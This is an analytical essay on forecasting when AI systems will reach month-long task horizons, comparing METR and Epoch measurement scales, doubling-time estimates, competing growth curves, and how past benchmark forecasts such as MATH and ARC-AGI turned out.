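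Errors in the reported times flatten a curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference from METR. METR's shortest tasks explain little of it, since leaving them out hardly changed the slope of METR's curve. The subject matter can't be the whole explanation either, since the curve for computer and mathematical jobs was nearly as flat as the overall one.

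The form of the tasks probably matters more. Each example had to include all the necessary information in about 150 words, and the models had to answer in at most 700. A person doing a 20-hour job may spend much of that time finding out what those 150 words already contain. If so, the study is weak evidence that AI can do 20-hour jobs, but good evidence that the time a task takes a person can measure something other than the difficulty of the part given to the AI.

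### Equal steps on the scale

A forecast also depends on which steps the scale treats as equal. Suppose the best system's ability was 1, 2 and 3 in three successive years. Suppose also that tasks become one unit harder each time their length grows tenfold, and that the longest task in the benchmark has a difficulty of 5. A target ten times longer than that task has a difficulty of 6, and at one unit a year the best system reaches it in three years.

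Now replace every number $x$ on the scale with $2^x$, and rewrite the success curve to match:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\log_2 A' - \log_2 D')}}$$

Here $A' = 2^A$ and $D' = 2^D$. Each system has the same chance of passing each task as before, so records of passes and failures cannot be used to choose between the two scales. But the abilities are now 2, 4 and 8, and the two longest tasks have difficulties of 16 and 32. Extending the step between those two tasks in a straight line puts the target at 48. If ability keeps rising by its latest gain of 4 units a year, the best system needs ten years to reach it.

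If the forecaster stretched the original target and trend along with the scale, the date would still be three years away. The dates differ because the forecaster extended a straight line on both scales, and a line that is straight on one is curved on the other. The choice of scale therefore determines which pattern the forecaster continues past the data.

A careful forecaster would notice that 2, 4 and 8 don't lie on a straight line, but could easily miss a milder stretch in noisy data. Lewis argues that the size of the steps on the Epoch index comes from the logistic curve Epoch assumes. On that curve, improving from 80% to 90% on a benchmark is twice as large a step as improving from 50% to 60%. On a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the two steps are equal. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and Lewis notes that it fitted their data as well as the logistic curve did ($R^2$ of 0.868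 for the line and 0.864 for the curve).

The size of the steps on METR's scale is also open to interpretation. After a correction in March 2026, METR's estimates on the newer suite were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if each added minute of horizon were an equal gain in capability, the step between these two releases would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. He thinks the time people take on tasks explains much of the exponential growth in horizons. That time seems to multiply as tasks get harder for them, so steady gains in ability would appear as repeated doublings of the horizon. On this account, the logarithm of human time is a more natural scale for difficulty than human time itself, and forecasters already use the logarithm.

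A commenter on Lewis's essay replies that engineers rarely have perfect scales. They build a model that predicts the outcome they need from the quantities they can measure, and keep checking where it works. Lewis himself gives an example from chess, where rating systems replaced the bell curve with the logistic curve because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the bell curve predicted.

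The reply is convincing where there are outcomes to check. A scale on which past progress is steady and new results fall where expected deserves more trust than one that needs constant adjustment, even if nobody can prove that its steps are equal. But there are no outcomes yet for a month-long target. Two scales can predict today's benchmarks equally well and still imply different dates for that target, so a forecaster should try more than one before choosing a date.

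### How forecasters choose the target

The simplest target to place on the scale is METR's month of work, which it defines as 167 working hours. METR still regards the date of reaching this target as one of the main results of its original study. But METR's tasks are all self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. The target therefore means a month of METR-style work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A forecast about an ordinary month-long project in a company has to allow for the difference, and the test results don't show how much to allow.

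To place the same target on the Epoch index, a forecaster can use the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to systems that have both an ability estimate $C$ and a METR time horizon:

$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The units work out as minutes. For GPT-5, with an ability of 2.65, the formula gives about 3 hours, which lies between METR's two estimates of 138 and 214 minutes. Solving for 167 hours gives

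$$C = \frac{\ln(10{,}020) + 4.58}{3.69} \approx 3.74$$

The target is thus 1.09 units above GPT-5, slightly more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to a random 60% of the systems and checked it on the other 40%. Like the held-out families, this check tests prediction inside the range. The month-long target is 55 times the horizon the formula gives for GPT-5. If the slope above GPT-5 were a fifth lower, the target would be 1.36 units away instead of 1.09.

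A horizon in weeks can mean weeks around the clock or working weeks of 40 hours, and confusing the two shifts a target by a factor of about four, or two doublings. Ho and colleagues extrapolated to an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028 and reported a horizon of 17 weeks. The formula gives about 1,900 hours for that ability, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 working weeks. Their figure matches neither, but it is much closer to the first. If they counted weeks around the clock, 17 weeks would be about 17 months of ordinary work.

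A target is harder to place on the scale when it starts as a job description. The AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, forecast a "superhuman coder". Epoch AI quotes the definition as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. That description doesn't imply a task length, so forecasters have to judge how long a horizon would be enough. AI Futures, the group behind the scenario, extends the trend in 80% horizons until the horizon is between about 3 and 125 years long, according to Lewis.

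The ends of that range are 5.4 doublings apart, or about three years of progress at 207 days per doubling. Even a modest revision counts. Lowering a requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by 1.6 doublings, or about 11 months, without any new test result. (The assumed growth curve can matter more still. METR notes that one parameter for how growth speeds up can move AI Futures' date for an automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.)

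It is also unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. METR asks whether a system with that horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the project with no feedback at all. METR's suite has no tasks in which a system works with a person over several exchanges, so it gives no basis for choosing between the two.

### Whether long tasks are chains of short ones

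A straight conversion curve is most plausible if a long task is just many short ones in a row. In the simplest version, a system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, and its success rate at length $t$ is

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. A system with a 12-hour horizon then has about a 5.6% chance of failing in each hour. It would almost never finish a 167-hour task, but it needs no new skill to do so. It only has to reduce its hourly chance of failure to 0.4%, about a fourteenth of the current value.

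The number of critical steps need not grow in proportion to time. Mertens and colleagues describe a chain in which a task of length $T$ has $N_0 T^{\gamma}$ steps that must all go right. A task that is ten times longer has ten times as many such steps if $\gamma$ is 1, but fewer than twice as many if $\gamma$ is 0.25, in which case success declines slowly with length. A low $\gamma$ could explain why workplace tasks and questions about videos have flatter curves than METR's software tasks. The target derived from a chain also depends on $\gamma$, which may change at lengths nobody has tested.

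Epoch AI argues that a long task is more than a series of short ones. Otherwise, a system that could do every one-second task could automate the whole economy, since any job can in principle be split into such tasks. Splitting a job creates new work, because each piece depends on context from the others and someone has to find out which piece caused a bad result. For example, a language model can write a good email in seconds, but it may not know what the sender and recipient agreed last week or whether the recipient wants the job on offer.

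Other evidence is mixed. Mertens and colleagues found that newer systems improved on older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Larger models, though, had a clear advantage over smaller ones on short tasks but only a modest one on long tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that even if long tasks are chains of parts, systems may need extra training to combine them. But each system in their study wrote only one short answer, so this is weak evidence about projects that take weeks.

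Models can also reach the target earlier if developers soon supply a missing skill. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark of everyday computer use, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to one weakness, inaccurate mouse clicks. The chain account implies steadier progress, with each gain in reliability extending the horizon a little.

For software tasks that take people between 30 minutes and 30 hours, the nearly straight conversion curve favors the chain account. It is poor evidence against the other account, because skills that matter only in longer projects wouldn't affect these results. How much weight to give each account depends on the target. A month-long project with complete written instructions and an automatic test may be a longer version of what METR already measures. If the project depends on colleagues' feedback or changing requirements, its human working time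 probably places it too low on the scale.

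## Projecting the trend up to the target

Suppose a forecaster accepts that a month-long software project lies at 167 hours on METR's scale. The date then depends on how fast horizons grow. If they double at a steady pace, the wait is

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{t}{h}$$

where $h$ is the best current horizon, $t$ is the length of the target and $d$ is the doubling time. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which leaves 3.4 doublings to go.

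### Three doubling times from the same measurements

METR published three doubling times in January 2026, which differ in the year the trend starts:

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | From 16 to 1,670 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | 29 months |
| 2019 | 196 days | 22 months | 43 months |

Counting from April 2026, systems would reach the 167-hour target in February 2027, July 2027 or February 2028. A later starting year captures the current pace better but leaves fewer systems to estimate it from. The 95% interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to a wait of 12 to 18 months.

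The choice of tasks matters about as much. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on its previous suite and 131 days on the new one. The new suite lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent systems, which made the line between them steeper. Leading systems also crossed the flat stretch in Fithian's conversion curve, from 2 to 30 minutes, in 2023 and 2024, which is another reason to distrust the shortest doubling times.

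Forecasters also have to decide whether to start from the best system or from the trend line. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, start from the line. With a doubling time of 129 days, their projection reaches 167 hours in September 2027, with an interval from April 2027 to February 2028. With the trend since 2019, it reaches 167 hours in November 2028. Both dates are later than the table implies because the newest systems lie above the line. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves the dates to September 2028 and August 2030.

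### Why mistakes about the target look cheap

If the target is ten times longer than the forecaster assumed, reaching it takes 3.3 more doublings, whatever the starting point. At 89 days per doubling, that moves the projected date back by about 10 months. Naam points out that even a hundredfold error adds about seven doublings. This is why forecasters who disagree widely about what a system must be able to do can still give dates within a few years of each other.

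That reassurance holds only if each doubling of task length requires the same gain in ability. Suppose the conversion curve steepens, so that beyond 30 hours each doubling adds twice the usual difficulty. With a doubling time of 131 days, the wait for the 167-hour target rises from 15 months to 25, and the wait for the target ten times longer rises from 29 months to 54. The same tenfold mistake then shifts the forecast date by 29 months instead of 14. If the curve kept getting steeper, each further tenfold mistake would shift the date by more than the last.

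### Four growth curves that fit equally well

Steady doubling is an assumption. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared it with three alternatives by fitting an item response model to METR's newer results four times, each time assuming a different curve for ability over time. The model used a straight conversion curve and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

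If ability rises in a straight line, horizons double at a constant pace, which Moss estimates at 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). On a quadratic curve, the doublings come faster and faster. A power law can speed up or slow down, and in Moss's fit it speeds up. The saturating curve levels off at a ceiling. All four fit METR's results about equally well, but they lead to very different dates for 50% success:

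| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

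The mean dates from the first three curves differ by up to 10 months for a one-month horizon and up to 31 months for a 125-year horizon, which some forecasters use as the target for fully automated coding. The shape of the curve therefore matters more for more distant targets. Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow because the fit treats the human times as exact.

Moss's one-month dates look late if a month means 167 working hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's roughly 5 hours in November 2025, a doubling time of 4.3 months leads to 167 hours in September 2027, a year before Moss's linear date. If a month instead means every hour of the day, it is about 730 hours, which takes about two more doublings and fits that date better.

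A METR researcher replied that the measurements go back to 2019 and that some of the curves probably wouldn't fit the early years. They guessed that steady doubling and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older systems, the four curves again fitted about equally well, although no single smooth curve fitted a visible kink in 2024 well. Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date stayed at Moss's prior, so the measurements contained practically no information about it.

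METR prefers steady doubling to a hyperbolic curve because steady doubling fitted systems released up to March 2025 much better. A hyperbolic curve also becomes infinite at a finite date. METR rejects S-curves because their early part looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it doesn't make a ceiling unlikely.

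### Typical tasks and randomly drawn ones

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The claim depends on whether the 80% refers to tasks of typical difficulty for their length or to tasks drawn at random. Suppose that a third of one-hour tasks are easy for their length, a third are typical and a third are hard, and that a system passes them 97%, 80% and 35% of the time. It passes a typical one-hour task 80% of the time but a randomly drawn one only 71% of the time, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. Randomly drawn tasks would have to be shorter for the system to pass 80% of them, so the second definition gives a shorter horizon. At 50%, the easy and hard tasks offset each other, and both definitions give the same horizon.

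In Moss's fit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for typical tasks but only about 50 seconds for randomly drawn ones. METR had reported 15 minutes. Requiring 80% success on randomly drawn tasks instead of typical ones moves the projected date of a one-month horizon from February 2029 to October 2030 on the linear trend, and from February 2028 to January 2029 on the quadratic trend.

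The METR researcher objected that METR's method is closer to describing randomly drawn tasks than typical ones. METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks of a given length, easy and hard, so variation in difficulty already flattens the curve. For the most recent system in the comparison, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, whereas Moss's figures were about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 for randomly drawn ones. Moss conceded being wrong to say that METR's figure describes typical tasks, but doubted that it describes randomly drawn ones either.

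A statistician who works with METR agreed that the horizon should be defined for randomly drawn tasks, but their own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The likely reason is that many task lengths are rough estimates. Moss's fit treats errors in those lengths as real differences in difficulty, which exaggerates how much tasks vary and shortens the horizon for random draws. Moss replied that 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the analyst's prior. The tenfold gap is therefore doubtful, but a forecaster who needs 80% reliability still needs to know which tasks that figure refers to.

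### Epoch's projection and its backtest

Ho and colleagues found that the ability of leading systems on Epoch's scale had risen by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). They extended that pace for three more years and projected a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028 (95% interval 2.6 to 30). Their conversion formula implies that horizons double about every 4 months.

The upper end of that interval looks too low. If ability grew by 0.67 units a year for three years, the formula would give a horizon of about 64 weeks rather than 17. The lower end leaves more room, since growth of 0.45 units a year would still give about 6 weeks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their projection doesn't account for what drives the trend, so a slowdown in computing power or a speed-up from AI-assisted research could make it wrong.

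Ho and colleagues tested the method by fitting the line only to systems released before September 2024 and projecting it a year ahead. The real systems were slightly more capable than the line predicted. Every system that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers had deliberately picked a date just before these models arrived, which made the test hard. But the test covered only one year, whereas the projection covers three.

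Malo and colleagues ran a similar test on METR's horizons with a cutoff in February 2025. All eight later systems in their data had longer horizons than the earlier trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6, or almost two doublings.

Ho and colleagues also fitted a line that could bend once. It bent in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out five months later, so either something else contributed or the method can't date the change precisely. The method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

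The bend shifts the forecast for the month-long target by about 18 months. The target lies 1.09 units above GPT-5 on this scale. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, systems would reach it in March 2027 at the faster pace and in September 2028 at the slower one.

### The case for faster growth

One argument for faster growth is that very long tasks may not need many new skills. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a common view that a system able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. Later doublings would then require less progress than earlier ones. If each doubling takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before, $n$ doublings take

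$$T = d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

With a first doubling of 131 days and $r = 0.9$, the 167-hour target is 13 months away instead of 15. A horizon of 125 working years is less than three years away instead of five. After 3.6 years the formula gives an infinite horizon.

People debating AI 2027's timelines disagreed about that infinity. Critics argued that a system with a thousand-year horizon could reliably do work that would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years, which would already make it a superintelligence. They saw no reason for horizons to shoot up to infinity. A defender answered that the system would get proportionally more time on longer tasks, so it would only have to match the immortal graduate. If AI can eventually match people on tasks of any length, its horizon has to become infinite at some point.

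One critic replied that this makes the horizon useless for explaining rapid progress, since a system that needs centuries to do a task can't use that ability to improve itself by next year. Near the model's end point, its horizons grew by 100 orders of magnitude within nanoseconds.

The critic is right that nobody should follow the formula to its end. But a forecaster with a month-long target uses only the first few doublings, where assuming acceleration changes the date by less than two months. For a target of 125 years, the same assumption makes the date more than two years earlier, and the forecaster needs better grounds for it than the formula.

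The other main argument is that AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure in several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR dispute. Even if Kwa is right, doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace of progress, because experiments also require computing power.

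### The case for slowing

The horizon's steady doubling may depend on developers buying ever more computing power. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that if a long task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, halving the error rate on each step roughly doubles the horizon. Error rates follow a power law, falling as the computing power used in training increases. On this account, the horizon grows exponentially as long as training computing power does, and its growth slows if growth in computing power slows.

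This explains the shape of the trend better than its speed. By Fogelson and colleagues' figures, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much computing power under a standard scaling law. To halve it every 131 days, developers would have needed a 90-fold increase each time, which is implausible even if better algorithms count as extra computing power.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of horizon growth (range 31 to 71%) and more computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to 285 days, and the 167-hour target would be 32 months away instead of 15. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

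A milder slowdown could come as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts that succeed or fail, takes up more of developers' spending on computing power. While its share is small, developers can expand it much faster than their total budget, but they can't do so indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that share is sizable.

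Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fits the evidence as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell in June 2025. The inflection point of such a curve is halfway to its ceiling. The best horizons at the time were a little over an hour and a half, so the ceiling would be between three and four hours. METR has since measured horizons of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Mythos, which rules that curve out.

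Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss than their first. It multiplies base ability by a gain from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They prove that a product of S-curves that rise at different times can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's original trend until July 2026, then falls below it.

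The fitted numbers were probably too low even before that, since Opus 4.6 lay above METR's original trend in February. The underlying idea could still be right, in which case exponential growth would continue only if developers kept finding advances as important as reasoning. A past trend in horizons can't show when the next such advance will arrive. Ge and colleagues present their work as a plausible alternative and acknowledge that they judged its fit on the same data they used to build it.

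### Measurements since mid-2026

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite can't show whether growth has sped up, because the newest systems are at the top of its range. The result for Opus 4.6 was already ambiguous, since according to Todd it was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on or slightly below it at 80%. Lee wrote in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact.

The strongest evidence for faster growth comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Progress on Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with great uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

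If horizons everywhere sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of 89 days would shrink to 47, and going from 16 to 167 hours would take about 5 months. There are good reasons to doubt this assumption. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR thinks progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The result also depends partly on unreleased models. With public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

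Naam reports a less dramatic estimate by Todd, based on Anthropic's index, which puts the strongest available systems at tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If the estimate refers to 50% success, it is close to the trend: with a doubling time of 131 days, 16 hours in April would have become about 42 by October.

Naam's own evidence suggests that time horizons grow more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. By his calculation, AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 15 months at 89 days per doubling, if horizons on real tasks grow as fast as those on benchmarks. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated horizon did. As long as the gap keeps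 widening, a forecaster can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of doublings.

Both sets of results could be right, because they come from different kinds of work. Anthropic's index, like METR's month-long target, covers well-defined tasks with checkable results, and progress on such tasks shows no sign yet of slowing. OpenAI's internal figures are more relevant to a month of ordinary work inside a company, but they cover only a few months, which is too short a period to establish a trend.

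## How past extrapolations turned out

Some older forecasts can now be checked because their dates have passed. In four of the seven cases below, AI managed harder tasks sooner than people expected. In two, AI could not do the harder tasks for decades. The last case is an expert's prediction of the order in which three unsolved mathematical problems would be solved.

| Case | Forecast | Basis | Outcome |
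|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH), 2021 | 10³⁵ parameters for 40%; a best score of 12.7% in June 2022 | A straight line through small models; judgement | 50.3% in June 2022 |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 85% in 2026 | Judgement | 87.5% in December 2024 |
| Hard contest programming, 2025 | 14% in 2026 | Judgement | 33% on one problem set soon after the survey |
| Go, 2014 | About ten years | Judgement | Less than two years |
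| Machine translation, 1954 | Three to five years | Judgement after a demonstration | Several decades |
| Chess, 1957 | Ten years | Judgement | Almost forty years |
| Three open problems, around 1920 | An order of solution | Judgement | The reverse order so far |

Only the figure of 10³⁵ parameters came from extending a fitted line, and that line was fitted to raw scores, not abilities on a difficulty scale. These cases are therefore better evidence about how people guess beyond the tasks they have measured than about any particular statistical model.

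### Competition mathematics

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions. In the paper's tests, GPT-2 and GPT-3 models answered 3.0% to 6.9% of the problems correctly. Six university students who each tried 20 problems got between 8 and 18 right.

Hendrycks and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to reach 40%. They assumed that every tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, adds the same number of percentage points. Two of their results are enough to reproduce the answer:

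1. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. That is 1.5 points for a 15-fold increase, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase.
2. Going from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, or about 26 tenfold increases.
3. Multiplying 1.5 billion by 10 twenty-six times gives about 10³⁵.

The estimate was extremely sensitive to small changes in the scores. With 5,000 test problems, chance alone could easily have made the gap between the two models 1 or 2 points instead of 1.5, and the same calculation would then have given 10⁴⁸ or 10²⁹ parameters. The choice of scale mattered as much. If a tenfold increase in size adds a constant amount of ability on the logistic scale, the same two scores lead to about 10¹⁹ parameters. Models of all these sizes are far beyond what any developer could build, so the practical conclusion seemed safe.

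Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers behind MATH, then commissioned forecasts from professional forecasters, who are paid for accuracy. In the late summer of 2021 they predicted a best score of 12.7% by 30 June 2022, rising to about 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found even these forecasts surprisingly optimistic. Google published a result of 50.3% on 30 June 2022. In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt reports that this result was far out in the tail of the forecasters' distribution. A second group, which he had hired separately, had put that score at roughly the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

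Google's Minerva had 540 billion parameters, about 10²³ times fewer than the straight-line extrapolation required. Google built it by further training an existing language model on web pages and papers containing mathematics. The model wrote out its working, and the system took the most common answer from many attempts. With a single attempt per problem, Minerva scored about 34%.

When Hendrycks and colleagues had models write out their working in 2021, accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake made the later steps wrong. The technique helped only once models made fewer mistakes per step. A trend measured on weak models can't include the benefit of a method that works only for stronger ones.

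But the paper also gave a reason to doubt its extrapolation, since extra training on mathematical exercises had improved a small model about as much as a 130-fold increase in parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues' conclusion that progress would need better algorithms was a better guide than their numerical estimate, which they had made conditional on scaling trends continuing. The extrapolation wrongly assumed that developers would change little apart from model size. The forecasters were free to allow for other changes but allowed for too few.

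Forecasters seem to have overcorrected the following year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for 2023 in *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, but the actual result was 69.6%. The best score before 2025 was 94.8%, according to the resolution of Barnett's (2021) question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

### Four slow years on ARC-AGI-1

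ARC-AGI-1 is a set of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few example grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024.

At that pace, reaching 85% would have taken another 64 years. Forecasters expected it much sooner. Six gave a median date of February 2026 on Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%*, and four gave a median of July 2026 on a similar question, *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%*. Both medians were still more than a year too late. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when OpenAI allowed it far more computing power.

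o3 passed the 85% threshold only in the more expensive of two runs. In the cheaper run, it made 6 attempts per puzzle for about $26. In the expensive run, it made 1,024 attempts per puzzle for about $4,560. ARC Prize could pay a person roughly $5 to solve the same puzzle. A forecaster asking when AI would reach 85% for less than $100 a puzzle would have had to wait longer.

More attempts explain only a small part of the jump. On the logistic scale, with a slope of 1, going from 5% to 75.7% is a gain of 4.1 units, while using about 172 times as much computing power added only 0.8. But even in the run with less computing power, o3 produced around 56,000 tokens per attempt, so it used much more computing power at test time than a model that answers directly. OpenAI had also trained it on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training,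 so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much it contributed.

The four slow years also gave an incomplete picture of what computers could do, because programs built for these puzzles were well ahead of GPT-4o. During the 2024 contest, ARC Prize's *3 Month Update* (2024) listed published programs that scored 26% without modification and four teams at 30% or more. ARC Prize estimates that simple brute-force search could have scored up to 50% years earlier. A forecaster who looked only at language models would have placed most of the puzzles beyond the tested range, even though other systems were already solving many of them.

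### Shorter lives for the successors

ARC Prize predicted from early tests that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles, even with a large budget. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which was not the one tested in December, scored under 3% at its low and medium settings, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. By the end of the year, the best score on the benchmark was about 54%. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* predicted more cautiously that at least one prominent deadline for human-level AI would probably pass before any system solved the benchmark, and this turned out to be correct.

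ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the earlier puzzles with small interactive worlds whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's results show scores rising from almost zero to more than 60% in about six months. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5% to nearly 100% in a little over a year.

| Benchmark | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
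| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3 (early version) | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3 | under 3% |
| | End of 2025 | Best system | about 54% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Best system | about 5% |
| | Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
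| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The last ARC-AGI-3 figure depends heavily on the test setup, so a forecast that doesn't specify the setup can be right under one and wrong under another. ARC Prize measured 62.7% for Astra with the software it uses for every developer's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed to help it keep track of a long session. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) found a similar effect on research-level mathematics questions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 of 100 when it couldn't run code, and 90 when it could and worked at its highest effort setting. In the first setup, it often used up its token budget on repeated web searches and gave no answer.

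In early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI had access to 28 of the problems and their solutions, while Epoch had withheld the other 20. The model solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it couldn't, so memorized solutions are unlikely to explain the result. This comparison partly tests whether targeted training explains such gains.

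Extending the first two FrontierMath scores in a straight line to September 2026 would have predicted about 65%. Extending them on the logistic scale would have predicted between 80% and 90%, which is closer to the result. This calculation is easy to make in hindsight, and the first score was based on only two or three solved problems. The final score also comes from the corrected version of the tier, and corrections can raise scores without any gain in ability. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), for example, none of the five systems solved one programming task until a missing requirement was added to its instructions, and then all five solved it.

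Some hard benchmarks lasted longer. In a podcast by Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking, says that GPQA, a set of science questions released at the end of 2023, remained difficult for AI until the winter of 2025, even though reasoning models arrived in between. His colleague Tom Adamczewski designed MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a system has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, to be very hard, but AI could already do many of its early tasks before he could release it. One task that systems had passed was to recreate a 16,000-line program, which he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

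### Hard programming contests

In mid-2025, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on programming contest problems. All 20 scored 0.0% on the hard problems. The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 53.5% of the medium ones.

This is a rare set of all-failed tasks with a difficulty estimate that doesn't depend on AI. The contest site Codeforces rates its problems by how people do on them. "Hard" meant a rating above 3,000. On the same scale, o4-mini-high had a rating of 2,116. The rating formula is the logistic curve in other units:

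$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D-A)/400}}$$

With $A = 2116$ and $D = 3000$, the chance of passing is 0.6%. The scale therefore predicted the row of zeros, and a model needed to gain 884 points to solve half of the easiest hard problems.

However, those ratings describe difficulty for people. Zheng and colleagues found that models did relatively well on problems that depend on knowledge of standard techniques and badly on those that depend on a single unexpected insight. Models might therefore have been much closer to solving a hard problem of the first kind than its rating suggested.

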